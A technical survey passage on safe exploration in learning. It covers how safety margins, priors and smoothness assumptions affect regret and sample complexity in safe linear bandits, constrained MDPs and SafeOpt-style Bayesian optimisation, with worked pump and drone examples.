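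A Δ of zero is normal. For instance, the pump's best safe speed is the one at which strain reaches the limit, unless the dial reaches its maximum first. A very small Δ helps little. On the same rough scale, a Δ of 0.1 requires 100 random rounds and a Δ of 0.01 requires 10,000. In a million-round run, a Δ below 0.01 would require a longer random phase than a Δ of zero does.

The learner also has to know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to stop the random phase early. Otherwise it has to allow for a Δ of zero and may spend 10,000 rounds on random actions when 100 would have been enough. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that keeps a cautious running estimate of Δ and ends the random phase once it has lasted long enough for that estimate. In their simulations, where Δ was positive, this reduced regret compared with assuming that Δ was zero, but they did not prove a better bound for it.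 In another simulation, leaving out the random phase made regret much worse.

### What a vaguer prior costs

The prior enters Safe-LUCB through S, the greatest length that θ could have. For a given action x, the harm θ·(Bx) is greatest when θ points in the same direction as Bx, and it then equals S times the length of Bx. Before it has any data, the learner can therefore be sure only of actions for which

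length of Bx ≤ c/S.

If S doubles, the radius of this first safe region is halved.

Small actions also reveal less. A reading at x shows θ·x plus noise, and the noise stays the same when x gets smaller. Halving the action halves the signal, so the learner needs four times as many readings for the same precision. For random actions on the edge of the first region, Amani and colleagues' formulas put the information per trial in the least informative direction at up to

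(c/S)² / (d × ‖B‖²),

where ‖B‖ is the greatest factor by which B can lengthen an action. The information per trial thus falls as 1/S².

The pump illustrates the effect with speed as its only setting. Suppose volume and strain both equal speed multiplied by the same unknown coefficient, the strain limit is 10, and the operator can read only the volume, with a standard error of 2. If the engineers know the coefficient is at most 1, they can start at speed 10, and one reading gives them the coefficient with a standard error of 0.2. If they know only that it is at most 10, they have to start at speed 1, and the standard error is 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 without changing speed takes 100 readings in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

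How much this adds to total regret depends on Δ. If Δ is positive and known, the length of the random phase grows as S²/Δ², so a prior ten times as vague makes it 100 times as long. The regret from this phase is nearly fixed, so over a long enough run it becomes small compared with the √T term. If Δ is zero, the error after T′ random rounds is proportional to S/√T′, and the best length of the random phase grows as (S × T)^(2/3). A prior ten times as vague then raises the regret bound about 4.6 times, and a longer run does not reduce this factor. Both calculations leave out S's smaller effect on the size of the confidence set.

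If S is too small, the prior is wrong. If θ is twice as long as the learner assumes, the first region can include actions that do twice the permitted harm, and the learner may choose one in the first round. The confidence set also depends on S and may be too small. Safe-LUCB does not check the loss readings for signs that θ is longer than assumed. *Safety by Design* treats the first round as a separate problem because the learner has no observations yet.

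### Whether the slower rate is unavoidable

Amani and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when Δ is zero. Later work has reached √T in several similar problems, but those results do not carry over directly to the problem Amani and colleagues studied. They also do not show that T^(2/3) is unavoidable in that problem.

The difficulty in Safe-LUCB's setting is that the learner observes the loss of the action it chooses, but the harm of an action x equals the average loss of a different action, Bx. The learner can choose x many times and measure x's loss precisely while learning little about x's harm. It therefore has to spend some rounds on actions it would not otherwise choose. This problem doesn't arise in the one-dial pump example, because every volume reading also shows the strain.

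*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) avoids the problem by defining harm as low reward. The learner is given a baseline action with an average reward of at least b₀, and must, with high probability, keep the average reward of every action it takes above a lower threshold b. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so its average reward exceeds the threshold by at least b₀ − b, and Δ can't be zero. The algorithm's regret grows as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

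The algorithm explores by mixing an action it knows to be safe with a small random component, whose largest permitted share is proportional to (b₀ − b)/S. In the paper's simulation, the baseline reward b₀ was 2.24, the threshold b was 80% of that, and S was 1, exactly the true length of the unknown vector. The random share could therefore be up to 22.4%. With an S of 10, the limit would have been 2.24%, and each exploratory trial would have guaranteed only about a hundredth as much information.

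Khezeli and Bitar compared their algorithm with a conservative bandit algorithm that was required only to keep total reward high enough. In 250 simulated runs, their algorithm stayed above the threshold throughout, while the conservative one fell below it early on. Their algorithm's regret rose faster at first, then slowed as the set of actions known to be safe grew.

Under their algorithm, information in every direction grows roughly as √t. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) shows that growth as log t is enough under a similar limit on each round's reward, because the safe set need not expand in useless directions. After a million rounds, √t is 1,000 and log t is about 14, though both algorithms have regret of about √T.

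### When the learner can measure harm

Many machines have a gauge for the quantity that could damage them. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give the learner a noisy reading of harm after every round. Harm can then depend on its own unknown vector, separate from the one that determines reward. Their algorithm's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the best action lies on the limit. The learner does not need to know Δ or begin with a phase of random actions, because it learns more about where the limit is each time it acts near it.

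The prior still matters. The algorithm draws a random guess of the reward vector near its current estimate, then chooses the best action for that guess among those it can show to be safe. Because the shrunken safe set may leave out the best action, the algorithm has to spread its guesses more widely than it would without a limit. The spread grows with the factor 1 + 2LS/C, where L is the maximum length of an action and C is the safety limit. If L and C are both 1, the factor is 3 when S is 1 and 21 when S is 10.

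In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) describe a learner that picks a promising direction optimistically, then goes only as far in that direction as it can show to be safe. In their model, the learner can scale down any action, and the best action is always as far out as the limit or the range of the controls allows. Their regret bound also grows as √T, and the prior affects it through a factor that rises with the greatest possible length of the harm vector divided by the limit.

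Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, instead express the cost through a known safe action with reward r₀ and safety margin m. Their regret bound, with rewards between 0 and 1, is roughly

(1 + (1 − r₀)/m) × d√T.

If r₀ is 0.5, the factor multiplying d√T is 6 for a margin of 0.1 and 51 for a margin of 0.01. A safe action close to the limit is therefore a poor starting point, unless it already earns nearly the maximum reward.

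A simple calculation explains the ratio. Suppose the learner wants to try a better action but can't rule out that it exceeds the limit by e. It can stay within the limit by mixing in a safe action, which falls below the limit by a margin m. The safe action's share must be at least e/(e + m), which is 20% when e is 0.05 and m is 0.2. If the better action earns 0.5 more than the safe one, the learner gives up 0.1 in that round. When e is small, the loss is about 0.5 × e/m. As data accumulate, e falls roughly as 1/√t, so the total loss over T rounds is roughly proportional to √T/m.

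*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) notes that mixing a riskier action with a known safe baseline remains a standard technique. The safety guarantee depends on how the learner mixes them. If it takes an action partway between the two, that action is itself safe. If it picks one of the two at random, only the expected harm is within the limit, and the riskier action may still exceed it when chosen.

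The lower bounds suggest that a per-round limit adds more regret than a limit on total reward. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order d√T or (1 − r₀)/m², whichever is larger. With a margin of 0.01 and r₀ at 0.5, the second figure is 5,000, and it does not grow with T. Their upper bound multiplies √T by 51, which left open whether an algorithm could keep the regret added by safety to a fixed amount. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) largely closes this gap for choices among a finite number of options under a hard limit. It proves that the worst-case regret of any algorithm includes √T multiplied by the additional loss of the strictly safe strategy and divided by that strategy's safety margin. A learner with a limit on every round therefore can't save up a surplus to keep the added regret nearly fixed, as the company testing website designs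 could.

A learner that measures faster also needs a safety margin. In *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026), a learner that gets its information from quantum queries still needs a known, strictly safe baseline, and the bound on its warm-up overhead grows as the inverse of the baseline's margin.

### Corners and dead ends

The shape of the safe region also affects how much reward the learner loses to caution. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, study systems whose response is a list of numbers that must stay within a known region, though the learner doesn't know which actions keep it there. To allow for an error of e, the learner has to keep the response at least that far from every edge. This means staying about 1.4e from the tip of a right-angled corner, but about 11.5e from the tip of a 10-degree corner. If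 the best response lies at the tip, the learner therefore loses more reward in the sharper corner for the same uncertainty. In simulations with three regions that allowed the same maximum margin, the sharpness of the region affected regret.

The learner in this model observes the system's responses, but the proved bound is again T^(2/3). It holds for all convex regions and some others. The algorithm starts with a separate random phase, as Safe-LUCB does. The T^(2/3) rate is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that sharp corners make √T impossible.

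Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, provide some evidence that such exploration phases cause the slower rate. They consider losses that can change from round to round, with an unknown linear safety limit and noisy measurements of harm. The best earlier algorithm for this problem explored first and had a regret bound of T^(2/3). Their own algorithm learns about the limit while reducing its losses, and its regret grows as √T. After each round, the learner in their model can work out the loss every action would have produced, which makes its task easier than a bandit learner's.

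They also show that no algorithm can succeed when readings from the safe starting set give no information about other actions, as with lever A, and the best action lies outside that set. The safe set then cannot expand, so regret grows in proportion to time.

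## Sequential decisions with no violations allowed

In a bandit problem, each choice leaves the next round unchanged. But running a pump fast for an hour heats its casing, and a hot casing is under more strain in the hours that follow. The harm an action does then depends on earlier actions, so the learner has to judge whole policies instead of single actions. A ban on violations can make learning much slower. The slowdown depends mainly on how far below the limit the safest policy stays.

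### The constrained MDP and its margin

A constrained MDP has S states and A actions. Each action yields a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1 here, and determines the probabilities of the next state, which the learner doesn't know at first. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less: the learner multiplies a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total, so the learner in effect looks about ten steps ahead. It seeks the policy π that

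maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

where V_r and V_c are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and τ is the safety limit.

The Slater constant, ζ, is the safety margin of the safest available policy. If the limit is 4 and the safest policy for running the pump has a total cost of 3, ζ is 1. The bandit section's Δ instead measured how far the best action was from the limit. With γ at 0.9, ζ can't exceed 10, and it reaches 10 only if the limit permits every policy.

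### With and without small violations

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples a learner needs from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm samples every combination of state and action equally often and builds an estimated model. It then finds the policy that maximizes reward minus a weighted penalty on the constrained quantity, and raises the weight if that policy exceeds the limit or lowers it if the policy is below it. After many rounds, it returns a random mix of the policies it found.

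They consider two standards for this final policy. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward must come within ε of the best possible, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward requirement is the same but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. The numbers of samples are roughly

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without a safety limit. The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For a problem with 100 states and 10 actions, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 1, the formulas give:

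| Slater constant ζ | Samples, small violations allowed | Samples, no violations allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The formulas leave out large constants and logarithms. Those in the proof would raise the strict figures more than 100,000-fold if taken literally, so the table shows how the requirement changes with ζ and does not predict actual sample numbers. The ratio depends only on (1 − γ)ζ, which is the margin as a share of its largest possible value. A margin of 10% of the maximum requires 100 times as many samples, and one of 1% requires 10,000 times as many, however far ahead the learner looks.

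### Why a narrow margin magnifies errors

An example from Vaswani and colleagues' paper, applied to the pump, shows where the factor comes from. With γ at 0.9, a fast policy earns a total reward of 10 and exceeds the limit by 1. A gentle policy earns nothing and stays 1 below the limit, so ζ is 1. Choosing between them with equal probability meets the limit on average and earns 5.

Suppose the learner overestimates the gentle policy's cost by 0.1 and so believes the policy is only 0.9 below the limit. It must then choose the gentle policy 1/1.9 = 52.6% of the time, and it earns 4.74. If the fast policy exceeded the limit by only 0.1 and the gentle policy were only 0.1 below it, the same error would make the gentle policy appear to have no margin. The learner would then never run the fast policy and would earn nothing instead of 5.

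Errors in the other direction would lead to violations. To rule these out, the algorithm solves its estimated problem with a tighter limit, lowered by some amount e that covers the possible error. A policy at the old limit can meet the new one by mixing in the safest policy with a share of e/ζ. This gives up a reward of at most 1/(1 − γ) whenever the safest policy runs, so the loss is at most

e / ((1 − γ)ζ).

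This loss stays below ε only if e is no more than ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the learner has to estimate costs at least that accurately. If γ is 0.9 and ζ is 1, the learner needs ten times the accuracy it would need without a limit, and therefore 100 times as many samples by the inverse-square rule. When small violations are allowed, the algorithm can loosen the limit slightly instead. The best policy then meets the loosened limit despite estimation errors, so there is no loss to magnify and the formula no longer includes ζ.

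Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of problems that each differ from a reference problem in one transition probability. The difference would be too small to matter if only reward counted, but the strict limit magnifies its effect by 1/((1 − γ)ζ), so the learner has to examine every combination of state and action closely enough to detect it. This lower bound holds for γ close to 1 and small ε, so it does not show that the figures in the table are minimums.

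The ban on violations applies only to the final policy. While sampling, the algorithm tries every action in every state, including the most dangerous ones, but it does so in a simulator, so the additional samples take computing time and cause no accidents. The result also assumes that the simulator uses the true probabilities. A simulator that understates how quickly the casing heats up is equivalent to a wrong prior, and further samples from it will not reveal the error.

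### Long runs and several limits

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, drop the discount factor and judge policies by their average reward and cost per step over an unlimited run. The requirements are then roughly

relaxed: SA × M / ε²

strict: SA × M / (ε²ζ²),

where M measures how long the system takes to settle down and how much its starting state matters. Since ζ is now a margin per step, between 0 and 1, a ζ of 0.1 again means 100 times as many samples. The penalty for strictness is therefore not a side effect of discounting.

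These upper bounds depend on a technical condition about how much outcomes vary, and the strict bound also requires a positive lower bound on ζ as an input. The matching lower bound applies to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. For a narrower class of systems, Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds when the algorithm chooses where to sample as it goes.

The algorithm draws one policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. The limit holds on average over that draw, so some of an operator's hundred pumps could always run above it.

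Real machines often have several limits, for instance on strain, temperature and power. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm to d limits. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to d and its strict bound in proportion to d³, so going from one limit to ten raises the relaxed bound 10-fold and the strict bound 1,000-fold.

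Strict feasibility probably does not require d³. An earlier bound that Buckley and colleagues cite grows only linearly in d, but has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). For ten limits and γ = 0.9, the earlier bound is ten times lower, though Vaswani and colleagues point out that its analysis involves other quantities that may be large.

### Staying safe in every episode

A learner without a simulator has to collect its data on the real system. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider K undiscounted episodes of H steps each. With high probability, every policy the learner runs must have an expected total cost within the limit. The learner starts out knowing one safe policy and its cost, which is below the limit by a margin m.

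Before each episode, their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following:

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes, then raises both rewards and costs to allow for uncertainty. Like Safe-LUCB, it combines optimism about reward with pessimism about harm.
2. It checks whether the known safe policy passes under the pessimistic costs with half its margin to spare. If not, it runs that policy again.
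3. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

At first, the algorithm has to repeat the safe policy because its estimates are so rough that even this policy appears unsafe. The repetitions improve the estimates for the states the policy visits. Once the policy appears safe by a comfortable margin, similar policies also appear safe, and the algorithm can begin to explore.

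For margins of 1 or less, the regret bound is roughly

(H³/m) × √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/m².

The second term comes from repeating the safe policy, for up to about H⁴S³A/m² episodes under the bound. For a tiny problem with 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a margin of 1, this is 20 million episodes, and with a margin of 0.1 it is 2 billion. The margin also appears in the first term, because pessimism may exclude the best policy and the algorithm compensates by exaggerating the rewards of rarely tried actions, by an amount that grows as 1/m.

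In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and called its performance "singularly bad". Its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a long time, because its cost estimates were so pessimistic that it kept choosing the known safe policy. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is equally strict about safety but adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the transition probabilities most favourable to reward among those that fit the data. This reduces the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √S, or tenfold for 100 states. In their simulations, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods.

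DOPE still needs a safe policy with a known cost, and its bound still contains the factor 1/m. In Bura and colleagues' comparison, DOPE's regret bound is H/m times that of algorithms that allow violations during learning. For ten-step episodes, that ratio is 10 with a margin of 1 and 100 with a margin of 0.1. DOPE avoids violations, while the other algorithms can accumulate a total violation that grows as √K. The 1/m dependence also agrees with the simulator results. If total regret grows as √K/m, average regret per episode falls as 1/(m√K), and the number of episodes needed to reach a given average grows as 1/m².

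### When the known policy is barely safe

The known policy may be much closer to the limit than the safest policy is. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, therefore distinguish the known policy's margin, d, from the largest margin of any policy, ρ (the Slater constant). In their model, rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities.

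The starting point is an existing algorithm called S-OPS, which applies the mixing technique from bandit problems to whole policies. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the known policy and a more promising one. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, the known policy's cost is at most 8, and the promising policy's cost could be as high as 12. S-OPS then runs the known policy with probability (12 − 10)/(12 − 8), or 50%. If the learner can only bound the known policy's cost at 9.5, that probability rises to 80%, and the learner explores in 20% of episodes instead of 50%. If it believes the figure is 8 when it is really 9.5, and the promising policy's cost is in fact 12, the expected cost is 10.75, which breaks the limit.

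S-OPS keeps relying on the original policy, so its regret bound is about √T/d over T episodes. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by searching for a safer policy, without breaking the limit. After about 1/(dρ) episodes it has one with a margin of at least ρ/2, and uses that in place of the original. Its regret is roughly

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on how this depends on T, d and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors.

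With a million episodes and a known policy whose margin is 0.01, the S-OPS bound is 100,000, ignoring factors that depend on the problem's size. The MA-OPS bound is 1,000 + 100 if some other policy has a margin of 1, and 100,000 + 10,000 if no policy has a margin above 0.01. Starting with a barely safe policy therefore adds only a fixed amount to regret if much safer policies exist, but when even the safest policy has a narrow margin, the added regret grows throughout the run.

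When average rewards stay fixed, it is less clear that the growing term has to include the margin. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) reported that the bounds of all existing safe algorithms include the factor 1/margin, and called removing it an open problem. The factor also appears in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), which covers learners that must learn a compact description of a very large set of states. That method allows some violations, and its totals for regret and violation exclude the auxiliary runs it uses to learn the description. It needs 2H + 1 runs per round, so most of its runs may go uncounted.

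### Unknown margins and no margin

With a simulator, not knowing the margin ζ adds little to the number of samples needed. Vaswani and colleagues give a procedure that starts from the largest possible value of ζ and repeatedly halves it, drawing more samples each time, until the estimated margin is at least nine times the current value. This takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples and gives ζ to within 20%. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 1, that is 1% of the samples that strict feasibility already requires.

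In live learning, it matters more whether the learner knows a safe policy to start from. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is told only that some policy has a margin of m, not which one. It violates the limit in early episodes, but its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. That constant can be large. In the ten-state example with a margin of 1, its main term is around 200 million. The total also lets later restraint offset earlier violations. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the total nearly constant without such offsetting, and it doesn't need a known safe policy either.

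Zuo and Stradi's comparison of algorithms suggests how much a known safe policy helps. An earlier method that starts without one has a violation bound that grows as 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 when ρ is 0.1. Starting from a known safe policy with a margin of only 0.01, MA-OPS can find a much safer policy in about 1,000 episodes without breaking any limits during the search.

If ζ is zero, the safest policy lies exactly on the limit. Tightening the limit at all then leaves no policy that meets it, and the strict formula becomes infinite. The procedure for estimating ζ would almost certainly never stop, because no finite number of samples is enough to distinguish a margin of zero from a very small one. A live learner that knows a policy exactly on the limit can keep repeating it, but mixing in anything whose cost is uncertain could break the limit.

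Learning remains possible if the operator accepts small violations. The relaxed formula does not contain ζ, so it still applies. For live learning, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret and total violation both grow as √T when costs follow fixed probabilities, even if no policy has any margin. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total violation over a million episodes is about 1,000, or 0.001 per episode.

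### How well the bounds predict ordinary problems

These formulas describe the hardest problems of a given size, and many real problems are easier. The reward a learner loses by tightening a limit depends on how much reward each unit of the limit is worth. The strict formula assumes the highest possible value, 1/((1 − γ)ζ). *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* gives a tighter upper bound on this value for its own setting, equal to the difference in reward between the best policy and a safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin.

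Suppose γ is 0.9, ζ is 0.1, and the safest policy earns 9 while the best policy within the limit earns 9.5. A unit of permitted cost is then worth at most 0.5/0.1 = 5, compared with 100 in the worst case. The learner has to estimate costs 5 times as accurately as it would without a limit, which takes 25 times as many samples instead of 10,000 times as many. If the best policy would stay well within the limit anyway, tightening the limit slightly does not reduce its reward. However, the learner can benefit from a favourable case only if it can identify it. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm sets its tightening from ζ, γ and ε alone, so it would take the full number of samples.

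An upper bound may also be high only because the proof is loose. The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret bound that grew as 1/d² for small margins d. Zuo and Stradi reduced this to 1/d by using the fact that S-OPS seldom runs a risky policy when the known policy's margin is small. At d = 0.01, the bound fell 100-fold, although the algorithm still chose policies in the same way.

However, an algorithm with a good regret bound can still learn very slowly. Both Liu and colleagues and Bura and colleagues compare algorithms by the terms that grow with the number of episodes and omit those that don't. For OptPess-LP in the ten-state example, the omitted term is larger than the greatest possible regret until about 20 million episodes, so the guarantee is of no practical use before then. This fits the long delay that Bura and colleagues observed. The main terms for OptPess-LP and DOPE differ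 only by a factor of √S, even though the two algorithms performed very differently.

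## Tuning a machine safely when its smoothness is unknown

The guarantees for constrained MDPs depend on the number of states and actions, and most of the bandit guarantees assume that harm is a weighted sum of the settings. Many machines fit neither description. The settings of a drone's flight controller can take any value within a range, and performance may rise, fall and rise again as an engineer increases one of them. The learner's prior is then an assumption about how fast performance can change between settings, and engineers often can't put a number on that rate.

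### Predicting untried settings

Bayesian optimisation is a way of finding a machine's best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or money. After every trial, a program updates a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, then uses the model to choose the next trial. Computing takes few resources compared with running the machine, so the program can compare thousands of candidate settings before each trial.

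The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. For every setting, it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. The correlation falls as the settings get further apart, and the length scale is the distance over which it falls substantially.

Suppose the curve shows each setting's safety margin, so that positive values are safe. Before any trials, the model gives every setting an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exact measurement at one setting then gives 2. If another setting's value has a correlation of c with the measured one, its new estimate is 2c and its new standard deviation is √(1 − c²). The estimate is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44 if c is 0.9, and 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.87 if c is 0.5. A cautious learner that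 subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate gets 0.93 for the setting with a correlation of 0.9 and −0.73 for the one with a correlation of 0.5, so it can try only the former.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation does not make this subtraction. It selects informative trials, which tend to be far from the settings already in use. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) points out that this often leads to unstable controllers and system failures early in the search.

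### How SafeOpt works

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid such failures. They tested it on film recommendation and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the patient's comfort matters throughout the search. The original version uses a single quantity to measure both performance and safety, and a setting is safe if that quantity is above a threshold.

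The user supplies a safe starting set and a number L, the most that the value can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the Gaussian process and calculates a confidence band, which runs from β standard deviations below the estimate to β above it at every setting on a grid.
2. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting qualifies if the lower edge of the band at some known safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is still above the threshold.
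3. It lists the maximisers, which are safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
4. It lists the expanders, which are safe settings where a good result could bring new settings into the safe set.
5. From these two lists, it tries the setting where the band is widest.

If L is correct and β is large enough, SafeOpt stays safe with high probability and, for suitable kernels, converges to the best setting it can safely reach. Unlike trials of maximisers, which improve performance, trials of expanders may bring no immediate gain. Expander trials are one reason caution slows learning, because a learner without a safety limit could go straight to a promising setting.

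Berkenkamp and colleagues used a modified SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor drone. They adjusted two numbers in the controller that moves the drone along one direction, starting from values that flew it poorly but stably. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The algorithm chose among 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. In 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of measured flight, it found a smooth and fast controller without trying any combination below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable combination.

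The modified version doesn't need L, because it certifies settings directly from the lower edge of the band, but its kernel still encodes an assumption about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.05 for controller values that ranged over 0.7, which assumes that even small changes could affect performance greatly. They note that stronger assumptions would make the search faster but riskier. They also had to set the threshold below the starting controller's performance, because without that margin the algorithm couldn't certify neighbouring settings. The experiment shows that safe tuning can be quick on a real machine, but one sequence of 30 trials gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

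### How steepness sets the length of a step

A simple example shows how a loose assumption about smoothness slows learning. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10, every setting has a safety margin of exactly 1, and the learner starts at 0 with exact readings. If the learner knows that the margin changes by at most L per unit, a reading of 1 shows that every setting within a distance of 1/L is safe. Crossing the dial takes 10 steps if L is 1, 20 if L is 2 and 100 if L is 10. All three bounds are correct, since the margin never changes.

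With several dials, the learner may have to cover a whole region instead of a line. Halving the step length then multiplies the number of certified patches it needs by roughly 4 for two dials and 64 for six.

Noise makes the search longer still. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 2, and the operator wants the same 95% one-sided confidence as in the pump example. Part of the margin now has to cover measurement error, e, and only the rest is available for the step. If the averages come out at their true values, the total number of readings is roughly

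(10 × L / (margin − e)) × (1.645 × 2 / e)².

The first factor is the number of steps and the second is the number of readings at each stop. The total is smallest when e is two thirds of the margin. With a margin of 1 and an L of 1, this gives 30 steps with about 24 readings each, or 730 in all. Doubling L doubles the total. Halving the margin multiplies the total by eight, from 730 to about 5,800, because the steps get shorter and each one needs more readings. SafeOpt could need fewer readings because its Gaussian process combines readings from neighbouring settings.

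### Where the search stops for good

Now suppose the margin is 1 up to setting 4, falls steadily to 0.1 at 4.9 and is back to 1 at 5.8. The best settings lie beyond 6. Every setting on the dial is safe, and L is 1. If the learner has to allow 0.2 for measurement error, it can step from 4 to 4.8. The true margin there is 0.2, and the error allowance uses up all of it. The learner can't certify anything beyond 4.8, so it never reaches the best settings.

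More readings help only if they reduce the error. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2, the learner needs about 4,330 of them at a single stop to justify an allowance of 0.05, which would get it through the narrow stretch. If the gauge might be wrong by 0.2 in the same direction every time, no number of readings is enough.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore define the target as the best setting the learner can reach. To determine which settings are reachable, they imagine a learner that knows the safety values of its certified settings to within ε, adds every setting this lets it certify, and repeats until it can add no more.

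Bottero and colleagues' own algorithm chooses trials by how much each is expected to reveal about whether other settings are safe. It doesn't need L, which they call difficult to tune in practice. Its safety guarantee still depends on a second measure of smoothness, which is even harder to supply.

### The RKHS norm

SafeOpt is safe only if β is large enough for the confidence band to contain the whole curve throughout the run. The formulas that guarantee this have the form

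β = B + an allowance for noise,

where B is an upper bound on the curve's RKHS norm. The initials stand for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", the set of curves that a given kernel can build. To build one, take copies of the kernel's bump centred at settings x₁, x₂ and so on, multiply them by weights α₁, α₂ and so on, and add them up. The norm is then given by

norm² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where k is the kernel. For the usual kernels, the norm is larger for curves that are tall or oscillate rapidly.

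If a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, four such bumps far apart have a norm of 2, and a hundred have a norm of 10. All three curves have the same maximum height and the same steepest slope. An engineer who knows both still doesn't know the norm, because it depends on the whole curve.

The norm depends even on regions that a safe learner will never visit. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the desired position by a fixed number at every step. The system slowly settles if that number is 0.9999 but drifts away exponentially if it is 1.0001. This tiny change in the setting causes a large change in performance, and such a jump at the edge of the safe region can make the norm very large.

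*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known ways of expressing the norm. Some yield only lower bounds or require exact values of the unknown curve. Others explain what the norm penalises but don't produce a number. In their later summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently derive a reliable upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Engineers also can't find one by trial and error on the machine, because the safety limit applies from the first trial.

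Choosing a very high bound doesn't solve the problem, because it shortens the steps the learner can take. In the earlier example of an exact reading of 2, suppose the correlation follows the common "squared exponential" kernel. A learner that certifies settings directly from the band can move 0.83 length scales if β is 2, but only 0.20 if β is 10 and 0.10 if β is 20. If readings are noisy or settings lie on a grid, a learner limited to such short steps may be unable to move at all. In one illustration by Tokmak and colleagues, a bound of five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could try.

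### Violations and lost performance

Most programmers have avoided the problem by setting β to a constant, usually 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this rule of thumb on artificial curves with a norm of 10. With β at 2, the band failed to contain the whole curve in 27% of data sets on average.

The paper then reports 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on a single curve, the same one that produced the failure counts mentioned at the start. The rule of thumb led to violations in 2,862 runs, more than twice as many as the norm bound that was too low. That curve was the worst of the 100 tested, so its figures overstate the typical risk. The table gives the results for all 100 curves, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. Final performance is the chosen setting's height above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest height possible.

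| Method | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst curve | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
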